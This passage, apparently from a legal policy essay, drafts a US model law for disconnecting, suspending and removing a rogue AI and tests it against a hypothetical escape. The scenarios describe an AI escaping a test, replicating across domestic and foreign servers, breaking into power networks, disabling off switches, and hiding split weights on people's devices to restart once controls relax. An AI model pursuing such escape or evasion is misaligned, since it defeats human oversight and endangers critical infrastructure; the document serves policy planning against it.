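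Another option is to shut down the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses it had saved. The plan assumes the government could take control of all 12 organizations, but Vermeer does not identify a law that would allow this. He also considers AI tools that would spread from computer to computer to remove the rogue AI. Those tools would need an exemption from the hacking law at home and consent or a legal excuse abroad.

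A drafter can learn more from RAND's exercises than from these last resorts. In spring 2025, Smith and colleagues had four groups play a cabinet-level committee responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not learn that AI agents were responsible until a week later in the scenario. Until then they could not settle on a response, because they saw reason to prepare militarily if China was responsible but to work with China if a rogue AI was. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they were unsure how to shut down only the affected systems, and they wanted a plan that the government did not have.

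*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan at least lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. An American plan would be much easier to put into effect if its first steps already had legal authority.

### A model authorization

The following clauses assume that an official has made a finding under the model trigger.

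1. *Holder.* CISA's director holds the power. The director names at least three duty officers, one of whom is always on call. A duty officer may use clauses 2 and 3 if the director does not answer within 15 minutes.
2. *Block.* With one source of evidence, the holder may order an AI developer, cloud company or internet provider to disconnect identified machines or accounts for up to 24 hours.
3. *Suspend.* With two independent sources, the holder may extend the disconnection to 48 hours and order a developer to stop running the model that the finding names. FBI agents may enter a computer that the AI is using without its owner's permission, and disable the AI in a way they can reverse. They need a warrant first, unless waiting would endanger life, in which case they must apply within 48 hours.
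4. *Remove.* Deleting an AI or closing a whole data center requires approval from the secretary of homeland security and a judge. If waiting would endanger life, the secretary may act first and apply to a judge within 48 hours. Agents must save an offline copy of the AI if they can do so safely.
5. *Limits.* Nobody may use this law to shut down a power grid or a national network. Nobody may act on a computer abroad under it without the host government's consent.
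6. *Protection.* Officials acting within these clauses do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Wiretap Act, the Pen/Trap Statute or the Stored Communications Act. Customers may not sue a company for obeying an order in good faith.
7. *Compensation.* The government pays owners and customers who did not cause the incident for direct losses from its action. It makes a first payment within 30 days of a valid claim, and may recover the money from an operator whose carelessness let the AI escape.
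8. *Renewal.* An order ends when the finding lapses. To continue it beyond 48 hours, the holder needs a new finding and a judge's agreement.
9. *Sunset.* The law ends after five years unless Congress renews it. Acts that were lawful at the time stay protected.

The ladder ranks measures by the harm officials could do if they used them by mistake. This follows Gruetzemacher's rule that the damage justifying a measure should be roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. Clauses 2 and 3 cover his Class 0 and the milder parts of Class 1. The draft leaves out Class 2 because an agency director should not make a decision that could cut off food and water for millions of people, however urgent it seems.

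**Warrants without a crime.** Under clauses 3 and 4, the judge would ask whether the AI was on the machine without permission and whether the plan was safe, not whether anyone had committed a crime. A 1967 Supreme Court decision provides some precedent. It required housing inspectors to get warrants when owners refused entry, but did not require evidence of a crime. Disabling software is more intrusive than looking at wiring, so a court might want stronger evidence about each machine.

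**Compensation.** Innocent owners need an explicit right to payment because the Constitution may not give them one. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that police had not committed a "taking" that required compensation when they wrecked a Colorado family's house while pursuing an armed shoplifter who was a stranger to the family. Under clause 7, a clinic that lost $30,000 in appointments because it shared a server with a rogue AI could file a claim. Paying such claims would also give officials a reason to disconnect one machine instead of a whole building.

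The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent of clauses 6, 7 or 9, and would not let officials disable a machine themselves. But it would let the secretary subpoena documents and inspect a company's premises to check that the company had obeyed. The model authorization should borrow both powers, since a company that has lost control of its systems may wrongly believe it has shut them down.

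### Testing the draft in four places

Suppose an American developer's model escapes from a test early on a Saturday morning. By the time CISA's duty officer has two independent sources of evidence, copies are running on the developer's servers, on machines it rented from an American cloud company with a stolen credit card, on servers at the Department of Agriculture, and on 20 rented machines in Frankfurt. The copies are breaking into power companies' networks, but nobody is in danger yet.

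The table counts time from when the duty officer has the evidence until somebody may lawfully disconnect the copies, whether or not the owner agrees. All the times are assumptions except the one-hour waits, which come from the model trigger and from the international agreement proposed earlier.

| Place | Present law | Draft | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | One to three days, if at all | 1 hour 15 minutes | Present law: lawyers need time to find a power that fits and persuade a judge. Draft: an hour for the request to the developer, 15 minutes to issue the order |
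| American cloud | About 12 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes | Present law: prosecutors get a warrant to seize the rented machines. Draft: as above |
| Department of Agriculture | About 1 hour | About 1 hour | CISA has a directive ready and uses it in both cases |
| Frankfurt, without an agreement | About a day | About a day | The German government consents after consulting its lawyers |
| Frankfurt, with an agreement | Not available | 2 hours 15 minutes | Germany has signed, and does not reply within an hour of the request |

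Nobody seems to have published real response times for such a case, so the government should run a timed exercise with a developer, a cloud company and a foreign ministry.

If the owners cooperated, someone could disconnect the copies within minutes in any of the four places. The draft saves the most time when an owner refuses or cannot decide. A night-shift engineer at the cloud company may want to help but worry that customers will sue. Under clause 6, she could obey the order without waiting for the company's lawyers. Present law offers the least help when a developer refuses to act. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. An official facing a developer that refused to act might not be able to do much more.

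The draft adds nothing at the Department of Agriculture, where CISA should use its existing power and skip the one-hour wait. In the Frankfurt case, Congress cannot give American officials a right to act on German territory, and the kind of agreement in the table's last row does not yet exist.

The copies in Frankfurt could undo the success everywhere else. Suppose there are 20 of them and they double every six hours. After a delay of 2 hours and 15 minutes there would be about 26. After a day there would be 320, and some of the new ones may be back on American servers. Disconnecting the American copies first might also warn the others. The operating order should therefore have officials prepare all four actions together, and carry them out at the same time if the delay is short.

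The draft would fail against a faster AI even at home. If the number of copies doubled every ten minutes and the AI could find enough chips, it would multiply about 180-fold in the 75 minutes before the first order. No official could keep up, but an automatic circuit breaker might, if the cloud company had installed one and it detected the copying.

An order may also fail because the developer's off switch no longer works. The holder could then order the data center to disconnect the developer's machines. If the AI had disabled the data center's controls too, someone would have to pull the cables by hand. The evidence may be wrong even after two independent tests, so the first steps have to be reversible.

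Copies that are not running are even harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that officials have relaxed their controls, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the AI. Under the draft, officials could renew a finding only on current evidence, and a hidden copy produces none. They could not lawfully search every phone and laptop in the country for it, and the draft should not let them. They could prepare for its return by keeping the saved copy for study, sharing its identifying features with cloud companies, and having the next finding ready to sign.
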